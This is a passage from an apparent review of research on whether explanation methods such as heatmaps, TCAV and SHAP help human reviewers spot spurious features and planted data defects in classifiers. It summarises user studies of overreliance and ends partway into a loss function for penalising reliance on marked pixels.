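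They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noted that the heatmap for the second model had not highlighted the part they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly (1, 2 and 1), and there they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions. Judging a model by its predictions won't help reveal a spurious feature, because a model with that defect usually predicts well on familiar data.

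In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied defects that the reviewer does not suspect. Their three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. For instance, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group and trained a model as usual.

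Planting a signal does not guarantee that the model uses it, so they defined a spurious score. Write *f(x)* for the class that the model assigns to a picture *x* without the signal, and *x + c* for the same picture with signal *c* added. If *j* is the class that carried the signal in training, the score is

SC(c, j) = P( f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

The score is the share of pictures from outside the class that the model reclassifies into it when someone adds the signal. If pasting a tag onto 300 scans of older children and infants makes the model label 270 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The study counted a model as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

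These thresholds make it clear which models are defective, but they also exclude models that use the tag only sometimes. Such models may be common in practice and harder to spot.

Reviewers can compute the spurious score without an explanation. If they suspect the tag, they can paste it onto some scans and count how many predictions change, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. Explanations are therefore most needed when nobody suspects a defect.

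### What the heatmaps showed

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays, using four attribution methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The "tag-only picture" is the ideal heatmap for a model that depends entirely on the tag.

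| What they compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known defect:** spurious model on tagged scans, against the tag-only picture | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| **Unknown defect:** spurious against sound model, both on untagged scans | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| **False alarm:** spurious against sound model, both on tagged scans | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
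| **False alarm:** sound model on tagged scans, against the tag-only picture | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high figure is good in the first row and bad in the others. The first row shows that a reviewer who knows about the tag and looks at a tagged scan will usually see the tag highlighted. This doesn't hold for the blur, where the corresponding figures were only 0.13 to 0.21.

The last row is the most worrying because these models did not use the tag, yet their heatmaps still moderately resembled a picture that highlights only the tag. With the dog breeds, the heatmaps barely distinguished these models from those that relied on the tag. The input-gradient heatmaps had a similarity to the tag-only picture of 0.76 for models that did not use the tag and 0.71 for those that did.

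Such false alarms matter because most of the features a reviewer might suspect are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 models use the tag, and the heatmap highlights it in 9 of those 10 and in 45 of the 90 sound models. Only 9 of the 54 highlighted tags then belong to a defective model. A reviewer who has investigated several false alarms may stop investigating.

The figures for unknown defects are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the tag when it is unknown, because a reviewer gets no warning if spurious and sound models produce similar heatmaps on untagged scans. But for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Whether that difference is a usable warning depends on how much the heatmaps of two sound models differ from each other, which the table does not report.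 Even with that baseline, a reviewer in a hospital has no sound copy of the model to compare with the suspect one.

This test is also harder than many real reviews in one respect, because the reviewer sees only untagged scans. If a review uses scans from the hospital where the model was trained, many of them will have the tag. The copyright tag on the horse pictures was discovered because it was in the pictures under review.

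### Concepts and training examples

Concept-based explanations are weak in a different way because they test only the concepts someone supplies. The study used TCAV, which needs a set of pictures for each concept. A simple classifier learns to separate these from other pictures using the network's internal values, and this gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then measures how strongly a step in that direction affects the model's score for a class. When the researchers included the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV could show that the model depended on them. It was less effective for the blur, even when the blur was included as a concept.

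With only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of spurious and sound models. This does not prove that the scores are the same, but a reviewer looking at them on a bar chart would have even less evidence of a difference. A reviewer who has not thought of the tag will not collect pictures of tags, so the chart will lack the bar that would expose the spurious model.

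Software that automatically proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments might fill that gap. In the researchers' trial, it isolated the tag in only 25% of pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-point ranking, which orders training examples by their influence on a prediction, also depends on which scan the reviewer chooses. When the scan was tagged, the most influential examples included more tagged scans for a spurious model than for a sound one. To find the defect, the reviewer had to choose a tagged scan and notice what the examples shared. A common quality check on these rankings measures the share of top examples that belong to the same class as the chosen scan. This share was higher for spurious models, so the check could make a defective model look better than a sound one.

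### Two hundred reviewers

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed classifier. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, a training-point ranking, or the predictions alone, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median ratings.

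| Explanation | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded reviewers who saw no explanation were inclined to recommend the spurious model. With any of the explanations, their median rating fell to 3, the middle of the scale, so they hesitated but did not reject it. Among reviewers who knew what to look for, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. They could have seen the suspected feature as a labelled bar, whereas heatmap users had to judge a patch of colour.

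The study describes the asterisks only as marking statistically significant conditions, but its account of the analysis suggests that they compare each explanation with no explanation, within the same column. The asterisk on the blinded rating of 3 for TCAV would then mean that blinded users who saw TCAV explanations rated the spurious model differently from those who saw no explanation. Neither of the two analyses described compares ratings of the spurious model with ratings of the sound one, so the asterisks do not prove that people told the two models apart.

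The interpretation of the blinded 3s depends on how reviewers rated the sound model. Users of the training-point ranking gave it a 3 as well, so the ranking may have made them cautious about everything. Users of heatmaps and TCAV gave it a 4, so some of them may have noticed something in the defective model. We can't tell from the ratings alone, because a reviewer can give a 3 after identifying the tag or after finding the display confusing.

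Other experiments are more favourable to heatmaps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people studied the decisions of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, then predicted its decisions on new pictures. Three of the heatmap methods made them significantly better at this. But none of the methods helped people understand a model's failures on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same kind of experiment, adds that people predicted the model less well with uninformative explanations than with none. The husky and wolf task may be close to ideal for heatmaps, because it involves two familiar animals and one large, visible cue, the snow behind a wolf.

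*Two4Two* (2021) tested how well people find a model's biases without a heatmap. The study used generated pictures of two abstract animals, with one bias planted in colour and another in rotation. Thirty people saw only the pictures, sorted by the model's output. Of these, 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias, while 83% to 90% correctly rejected patterns that the model did not use. A follow-up with 50 people, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), also found that people struggled to identify both biases. An explanation therefore has to help reviewers more than a plain grid of pictures does, and nearly half of reviewers can already find a planted bias with such a grid when they have particular patterns to consider.

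### A signal that software can read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the 2022 measures underrate what explanations contain. They first objected that the measures lack a baseline. When they tested the measures on artificial heatmaps for a simple shape task, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for a known defect and pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random pictures, so the meaning of a score depends heavily on the set-up.

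Their alternative, the Explainer Divergence Score, replaces the reviewer with a classifier. For each type of defect, they trained 100 spurious and 100 sound models on small pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 50% is no better than guessing.

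The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D(spurious, sound),

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when spurious and sound models produce the same range of explanations and 1 when the two ranges never overlap. Because real classifiers rarely came close enough to the ideal, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

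| Accuracy across three planted defects | Flat shapes (dSprites) | 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training-point rankings | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All of these are better than guessing. In the 3D scenes, the classifier was still at least 98% accurate on heatmaps of pictures that lacked the defect and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in those heatmaps that a person could use, but they did not test any people.

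This is good evidence that heatmaps contain traces of a model's defects, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples that no reviewer has. It learned from 140 models labelled as spurious or not, and every spurious one had the same planted defect, whereas a hospital has only one model to examine. Because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each defect, the results do not show that it would recognise a new kind. The defect was unknown only in that nobody pointed to it in the picture. The two 2022 papers are therefore compatible, because a heatmap can contain information that the person looking at it does not see.

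### Groups of errors and the stories people tell about them

If people struggle to find a pattern by looking at explanations one at a time, software could first group related cases. Slice discovery algorithms do this by searching for groups of similar inputs on which the model makes many errors. A person then looks at each group and describes what its members share. AttributionScanner instead groups inputs by the features the model seems to use.

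In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of a model's failures are true. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and studied its natural errors. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the model's mistakes. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

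| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than a random selection of mistakes. Its score of 73% is among the most encouraging results for any tool of this kind, because nobody had told the students what to look for. But the students found PlaneSpot's groups as easy to describe as Domino's, even though about half of their descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

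A description could also fit most of the photographs in a group and still be wrong. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. The reason is how the algorithms choose photographs. For example, a model might miss 10% of giraffes everywhere, including 40 of the 400 that stand near trees. An algorithm looking for similar errors may pick 20 of those 40, and a reviewer who sees 20 missed giraffes beside trees would naturally but wrongly conclude that trees confuse the model.

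People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and at least one description differed from the others for 75% of the algorithms' groups. All three differed for 30%. One reviewer's confident description of a group may therefore reflect the reviewer as much as the model.

Slice discovery is less suited to finding spurious features than to finding errors in general, because it needs cases in which the feature misleads the model. In the invented hospital example, the tag or its absence misleads the model on 50 of the 1,000 scans. Half of these are from ill patients without a tag, and a reviewer may not notice that something is absent. If every ill patient had a tag and no healthy patient did, the model would make no errors for the algorithm to group.

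### Methods that name a suspect

Since 2022, researchers have increasingly tried to have software, rather than people, find suspicious features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that human inspection of explanations does not scale. Its method maps how the features inside an image model feed into one another, and flags a feature if the model relies on it to recognise a class but the two rarely occur together in unbiased data. In a model trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier work had found both, so they show that the method can recover real shortcuts but are weak evidence that it can discover new ones. The method also needs data in which the feature and the class often occur separately, and at the tag hospital they almost always occur together.

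Related methods cover other kinds of model:

- **Sound:** Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and present them for a person to judge. Their method revealed a model that used laughter to predict applause. They tested it with and without spurious correlations in the data, so it had a chance to raise false alarms.
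- **Images, without access to the model's internals:** *UNBOX* (2026) generates pictures that the model classifies with high confidence and collects words that describe them. For "baseball player", these were mostly about outdoor sports in general.
- **Text:** *UNMASK* (2026) combines the search for shortcuts in text classifiers with a causal check that the model uses them.

Not all the new methods deal with unknown features. Achara and colleagues' method sorts pictures by where a shortcut appears in them, which can reveal several patterns that an average heatmap would hide. But it compares the model under review with a second model trained to predict a known attribute of the patient or picture, so someone has to name that attribute first.

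Evidence from human studies has advanced less than the software. *DEXTER* (2025), which produces pictures and written reports about an image classifier, included a study in which 100 online participants judged how well its pictures matched what the classifier attended to. This did not test whether they could find an unsuspected shortcut. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants did mark spurious concepts for removal, but the instructions had explained the problem with the example of wolves and snow, so they knew what kind of defect to look for. For one of the two models, the researchers had also added possible spurious concepts to the list.

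A method that lists "graffiti" next to "freight car" gives the reviewer a suspicion to test, much as the experimenters did in the 2022 study. In that study, the hint led people to reject the spurious model only when they also had concept scores, and users of heatmaps stayed at 3. Naming a feature is more useful if someone then adds or removes it and counts how many predictions change, as with the copyright tag and the Ferrari. If the software names 50 features and 45 are harmless, the reviewer also has to decide which ones are worth testing.

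## How data scientists read the explanations they are shown

Data scientists ought to read explanations better than most people, since their job includes deciding which patterns on a display deserve a closer look. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by giving eleven data scientists a model with planted data problems. The researchers had first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they encountered in their work. They then built those problems into a public dataset from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

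For one of the problems, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made being 38 a spurious predictor of high income, and a chart of age against the model's predicted income showed a clear spike at that age.

### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to display in full. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

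score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each *f* can be a curve of any shape, so one chart per feature shows everything the model does with that feature. The spike at 38 is part of the curve *f₁*.

The other five used SHAP, a feature attribution method for models too complex to display in this way. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a reward fairly among a team. Suppose a model's average score is 0.2. Knowing a person's age raises the score to 0.3, knowing their education raises it to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 0.8. Age adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after education, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.2. Education gets 0.4 by the same method, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.6.

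Participants read a short tutorial, explored the data and the model in a notebook, and answered ten questions, six of them about the problems in this table.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
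| Arbitrary bins | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too little evidence | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The average participant found 2.5 of the six problems. The scoring was lenient, since any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests counted. The last two questions also nearly gave the answer away. The eleven participants found the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions directed them to the right place. One question, for instance, was how age related to income. A reviewer without such a question would first have to pick the age chart from all the others.

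The hypothetical calculation at the start assumed that half of reviewers notice a defect when the display shows it. If only a quarter do, reviews would repair about 10% of defective models instead of 21%. Eleven people are too few to estimate precisely what share of reviewers notice such defects.

Participants felt fairly confident about the explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

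### Why people accepted what they saw

Some participants noticed the spike and accepted it because it was on the chart. One GAM user remarked that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income, and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed what the model had learned, but this participant did not ask whether the model should have learned it.

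One SHAP user also ran a statistical test on the data. The result matched SHAP's on age, so the participant declared "All's good!" and gave the highest confidence rating. But the test used the same altered ages as the model, so it could not show whether the ages were right. To find the fault, the participant would have had to look at the records of the 38-year-olds or ask where those records came from.

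The tools' popularity also reassured participants. Both tools are free to download and widely used, and one participant reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but supposed that a popular tool would show them for a reason. Popularity may be fair evidence that the software computes its scores correctly, but it is not evidence about the particular model under review.

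Two participants made the opposite mistake and largely gave up on the tools. One became sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores. The same person noticed that the charts used different scales. Many others overlooked this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

### Nonsensical charts and readiness to deploy

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real explanations, and the others saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Anyone reading the rearranged charts critically should have noticed something wrong.

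Survey participants who saw rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than participants who did not. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable, and they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate the model as less ready to deploy. Over the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave a low readiness rating and 14.2% a neutral one, so about two thirds thought the model more ready than not.

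Many participants supported their rating with a story about why the chart made sense. One, looking at rearranged SHAP charts, concluded that a college education, a full-time private job, a civilian spouse and white race indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, looking at real charts, explained that widowed people would earn more because they inherit assets. Reviewers can easily invent a story like this for almost any feature, so it does little to confirm that the chart is right, but it gives them a reason to stop looking.

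Few participants expressed any suspicion of the tools, and most did not understand the charts well enough to conclude that the explanation was broken and the model fine. That conclusion could have justified these ratings, because the rearranged charts misdescribed a model that classified about 90% of people correctly. When the researchers asked what the score on each chart's axis meant, only 5.6% of participants described it accurately for charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% for each of the other two types. About half did not understand the scores at all, and often took them for the model's predictions or the true labels.

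The survey's more serious gap is that every participant judged a model trained on faulty data. Unlike the study of 200 blinded and informed reviewers, the survey had no sound model for comparison, so its ratings show a general willingness to deploy but not whether people would have preferred a model without the faults. Participants also could not explore the data themselves and faced no consequences for approving a bad model.

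GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when shown rearranged charts.

Experience helped slightly. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower readiness ratings. They also tended to be less confident in the explanations (correlation −0.17) and in the model (−0.27). Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they correspond to only about 3% and 7% of the variation between people. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no problems in rearranged charts.

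### Answering without ready-made charts

The 2020 studies could not show whether people would have done better without the tools, because every participant had one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. The researchers expected the tools to encourage "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. In Simon's theory of bounded rationality, this is a sensible response to limited time and information. It goes wrong when people judge what is good enough by a poor test, such as whether a chart looks right.

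The control group received the income data, a model and a notebook, and had to write code for most of the explanations they wanted. Two groups received finished charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The remaining two used interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let people filter the data or edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

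Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which change would move a person into the high-income class. Each question had two correct options and three wrong ones: one that matched a hasty reading of the charts, one that matched common beliefs about income, and one that was simply wrong. The table combines the first two as "plausible but wrong". Its last row shows the results expected from random guessing.

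| Group | Minutes taken | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Simply wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Guessing | – | 40% | 40% | 20% |

People with any of the tools finished in about a quarter of the comparison group's time or less, and scored barely better than guessing. This result is stronger evidence against the displays than the earlier survey, because the comparison group answered the same questions.

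The pattern of mistakes fits satisficing less well. If people settle for whatever looks plausible, most of their extra errors should be plausible wrong answers. This was true of people using the GAM charts, who chose such answers about 11 percentage points more often than the control group. SHAP users chose them only 3 points more often, but chose simply wrong answers 14 points more often. Some of them may have found the charts confusing and guessed.

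The experiment suggests that finished charts led people to stop early, but it does not prove that charts themselves harm understanding. The control group spent far longer on the questions, read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, and any of these could have raised their scores. They were also able to make their own explanations, with hints and links to help them. Someone who studied the same charts for twenty minutes might do at least as well as the control group.

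The interactive tools are the most relevant to steering interfaces. Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interaction would make people think more carefully, but it made the work harder without improving the answers. Users of the two interactive tools rated their effort at 4.5 and 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.3 and 3.5 for people with plain charts. One What-If Tool user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Participants only had to explore a model, not correct it, and a steering interface adds further controls to this kind of display.

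Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here too. More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and more inclined to think that the data contained errors (0.30). This may partly reflect a difference between groups, since the control group was both more accurate and more cautious. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who felt they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But those questions asked what a chart showed, such as which feature ranked third, and a person can answer them correctly, and know they've done so, without being able to judge whether the model should be approved.

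### Novices believe the tool and experts doubt it

Experience did not make satisficing less likely in the 2024 experiment, but it slightly reduced mistakes from reading the charts hastily. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of experience more closely. They watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic passenger list, a common practice dataset, with SHAP explanations of a model that predicted who survived. Participants thought aloud, took a ten-question quiz and discussed the session afterwards.

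The researchers sorted people by a test of AI literacy and checked the results in interviews. In a first round of recruitment, 400 people did well on the test. The researchers discarded that round because they found in the interviews that most of those taking part knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Online experiments that rely on people's own reports of their expertise may have the same problem without anyone noticing.

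Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model. They read every chart closely, went back to them before answering and sometimes gave up their intuition when a chart contradicted it. Experts started from their own ideas about the data, examined one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many could not find out how SHAP had calculated its values, so they ignored the values and wrote their own code.

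This kind of doubt should protect reviewers, but the experts sometimes doubted the explanation tool when the fault was in the model or its data. Some of the charts showed signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers. Several experts blamed SHAP for this and distrusted it even more. Only two of the twelve recognised that the problems were in the data and the model, and that the charts had helped to expose them. A radiologist would make the same mistake if they saw the heatmap highlight the tag, decided that the heatmap was faulty and approved the model.

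On the quiz, novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. The quiz tested how well people interpreted the model's outputs, not how well they found planted defects, so the scores don't indicate which group would catch more defects. Both groups reported similar confidence, roughly 6 out of 7. All participants were between 21 and 30, so data scientists with decades of practice might behave differently.

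Naqvi and colleagues suggest mixed teams in which novices inspect the charts thoroughly and experts question them, but they did not test such teams. Their observations suggest that hiring more experienced reviewers will not solve the problem by itself, because the experts also overlooked things, though for different reasons.

### Explanations for single decisions

Researchers have more often studied whether explanations help people decide when to follow a model's output in a single case. The results give some idea of which displays people can use, but accepting one prediction is a different task from approving a model.

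Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of explanation with 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Feature-based explanations were LIME attributions, shown as a bar chart for incomes and as highlighted words for biographies. Example-based explanations showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. These examples resemble a ranking of training points, but the researchers chose them by similarity rather than by their influence on the model.

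Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases with the model's help. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right only 62.5% of the time, so that it would make enough mistakes to study.

| Accuracy | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With the model and feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With the model and example-based explanations | 71.1% | 71.2% |

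People who were shown examples did better than they or the model did alone. When shown feature-based explanations, they followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

The examples helped because they could show that the model was unreliable on similar cases. When the model was wrong and the participant had originally been right, participants kept the right answer in 13 of 15 cases if the model had also misclassified both examples, and in 7 of 13 if it had classified both correctly. Feature-based explanations rarely gave such a clear warning, and they drew participants' attention to particular words before the participants had formed their own view.

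People's preferences did not match their performance. Eleven people preferred the feature-based explanations and ten preferred the examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations had done better with the examples.

Chen and colleagues treat their figures as exploratory because the sample was small. No group saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so some of the overreliance may have come from the predictions themselves. An earlier study by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature-based explanations, but it used only examples the model had classified correctly. Its participants therefore didn't get the warning that misclassified examples gave people in Chen and colleagues' study.

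That warning would probably fail for a spurious feature. Suppose the model at the invented hospital wrongly classifies a healthy patient with a tag as ill, and the display shows two tagged scans picked at random from the training data. Of the 500 tagged scans there, 475 come from ill patients, and the model is wrong about only the other 25. The chance that both examples are errors is therefore about one in 400. About 90% of the time, the reviewer would see two correct predictions and feel reassured. Examples can reveal that a model is unreliable on similar cases, but a shortcut makes the model reliable on the cases it was trained on. The examples would help only if the reviewer noticed the tag in both scans.

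### Fraud analysts and placebo explanations

Unlike these participants, the people studied by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024) had a professional stake in the decisions. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online shop and could approve each order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 orders under each of seven conditions. They saw only the order's details in the first condition, and also saw a model's fraud score in the second. Three further conditions added explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The last two added placebo explanations, which highlighted either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

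The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions:

regret = 1 − (revenue achieved ÷ revenue possible).

It accounts for the value of each order and the different costs of letting a fraud through and turning away an honest customer.

The fraud score alone cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds, while regret barely changed, from 9.5% to 8.9%. Adding explanations did not measurably improve the results. Regret ranged from 9.7% to 11.6% with the three real methods and from 9.0% to 9.7% with the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per order. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

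The analysts recognised the placebos as poor information and reported less confidence when they saw them. In this they did better than the data scientists in the 2020 survey, who rated rearranged explanations as no less reasonable than real ones. The analysts knew which details of an order matter, but the explanations they preferred did not lead to better decisions than the ones they dismissed.

An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same three analysts and the same three explanation methods, had found a benefit. Half of the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one. Analysts could not escalate an order, and the researchers counted correct decisions without considering the money involved. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to these choices. Similarly, testing a steering interface on a set of models of which half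 are defective could make the display look more useful than it would be where defects are rare.

Explanations may still help these analysts, even though the study measured no benefit. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP the first of the explanations and the placebos last, so practice may have affected the comparison.

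Some of this evidence carries over to judging a whole model. In both settings, people reported more confidence than their performance justified, so a reviewer's approval of a display is weak evidence that the review worked. The placebo conditions are also worth copying, because they show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to having one.

The finding that explanations did not improve single decisions applies less well to reviewers. An analyst needs help with one order, within about a minute. A reviewer can compare explanations across thousands of orders, and might discover that a model relies on browser type even if knowing this would not have changed any particular decision. But the analyst knows a great deal about the order on the screen, while a reviewer has to guess how the model will behave on cases nobody has seen yet.

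### Whether long experiments produce overreliance

Participants in experiments on single decisions often judge dozens of cases in a row, and tired people may start agreeing with the model to get through them. If so, the design of these experiments may cause some of the overreliance that researchers report. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this possibility in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). Their 47 participants guessed people's professions from 50 short biographies, either all in one session or five at a time with at least an hour between sessions. Within each group, some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw highlighted words as explanations. Each block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance from block to block.

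Overreliance generally rose as the experiment went on, while people spent less time on each biography. In the fitted trend for a single session, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction grew by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. This supports part of the objection, and a study with 50 cases may therefore report more overreliance than one with five.

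Overreliance per participant did not differ significantly between the short-session design and the other design. In the block-by-block analysis, people with short sessions relied on wrong predictions more, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had expected. Overreliance fell slightly over time only among people who had short sessions and no explanations, and the researchers urge caution about that result because the groups were small. Many participants found ten separate sessions annoying, so the design may not have reduced their fatigue. The researchers leave open whether long studies cause overreliance or whether people come to trust a model more as they use it.

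Fatigue cannot explain all of it, because the fitted trend starts at about 47% in the first block, when people had judged only a few biographies. Some of that 47% may be honest mistakes, because a biography that misleads the model can also mislead a person.

The objection is also weak when applied to the studies of data scientists. In the 2024 experiment, people with ready-made explanations answered five questions in about four minutes, and the eleven participants in the 2020 study answered ten questions. The fraud analysts judged long series of cases, but reviewing orders is their job, and a shorter test would have been less realistic. A better objection to the data-science studies is that participants examined an unfamiliar model and faced no consequences for approving it. A team responsible for its own model may examine it more carefully, but it may also have a deadline and a reason to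 want the model approved.

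## How a reviewer's correction changes the model

Once a reviewer has recognised the hospital tag on a heatmap as spurious, the model needs more training to correct the problem. The reviewer cannot fix it by hand because no single weight in the network represents the tag. The training can penalise the model for using the marked region, use altered examples, or start from a version of the model with the spurious concept removed. Each of these methods can reduce reliance on the marked feature, but the model may then rely on something just as irrelevant.

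### Penalising the wrong reasons

The best-known penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The reviewer marks the pixels that should not matter. *Aₙᵢ* is 1 if they marked pixel *i* of scan *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the network weights *θ* that minimise

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

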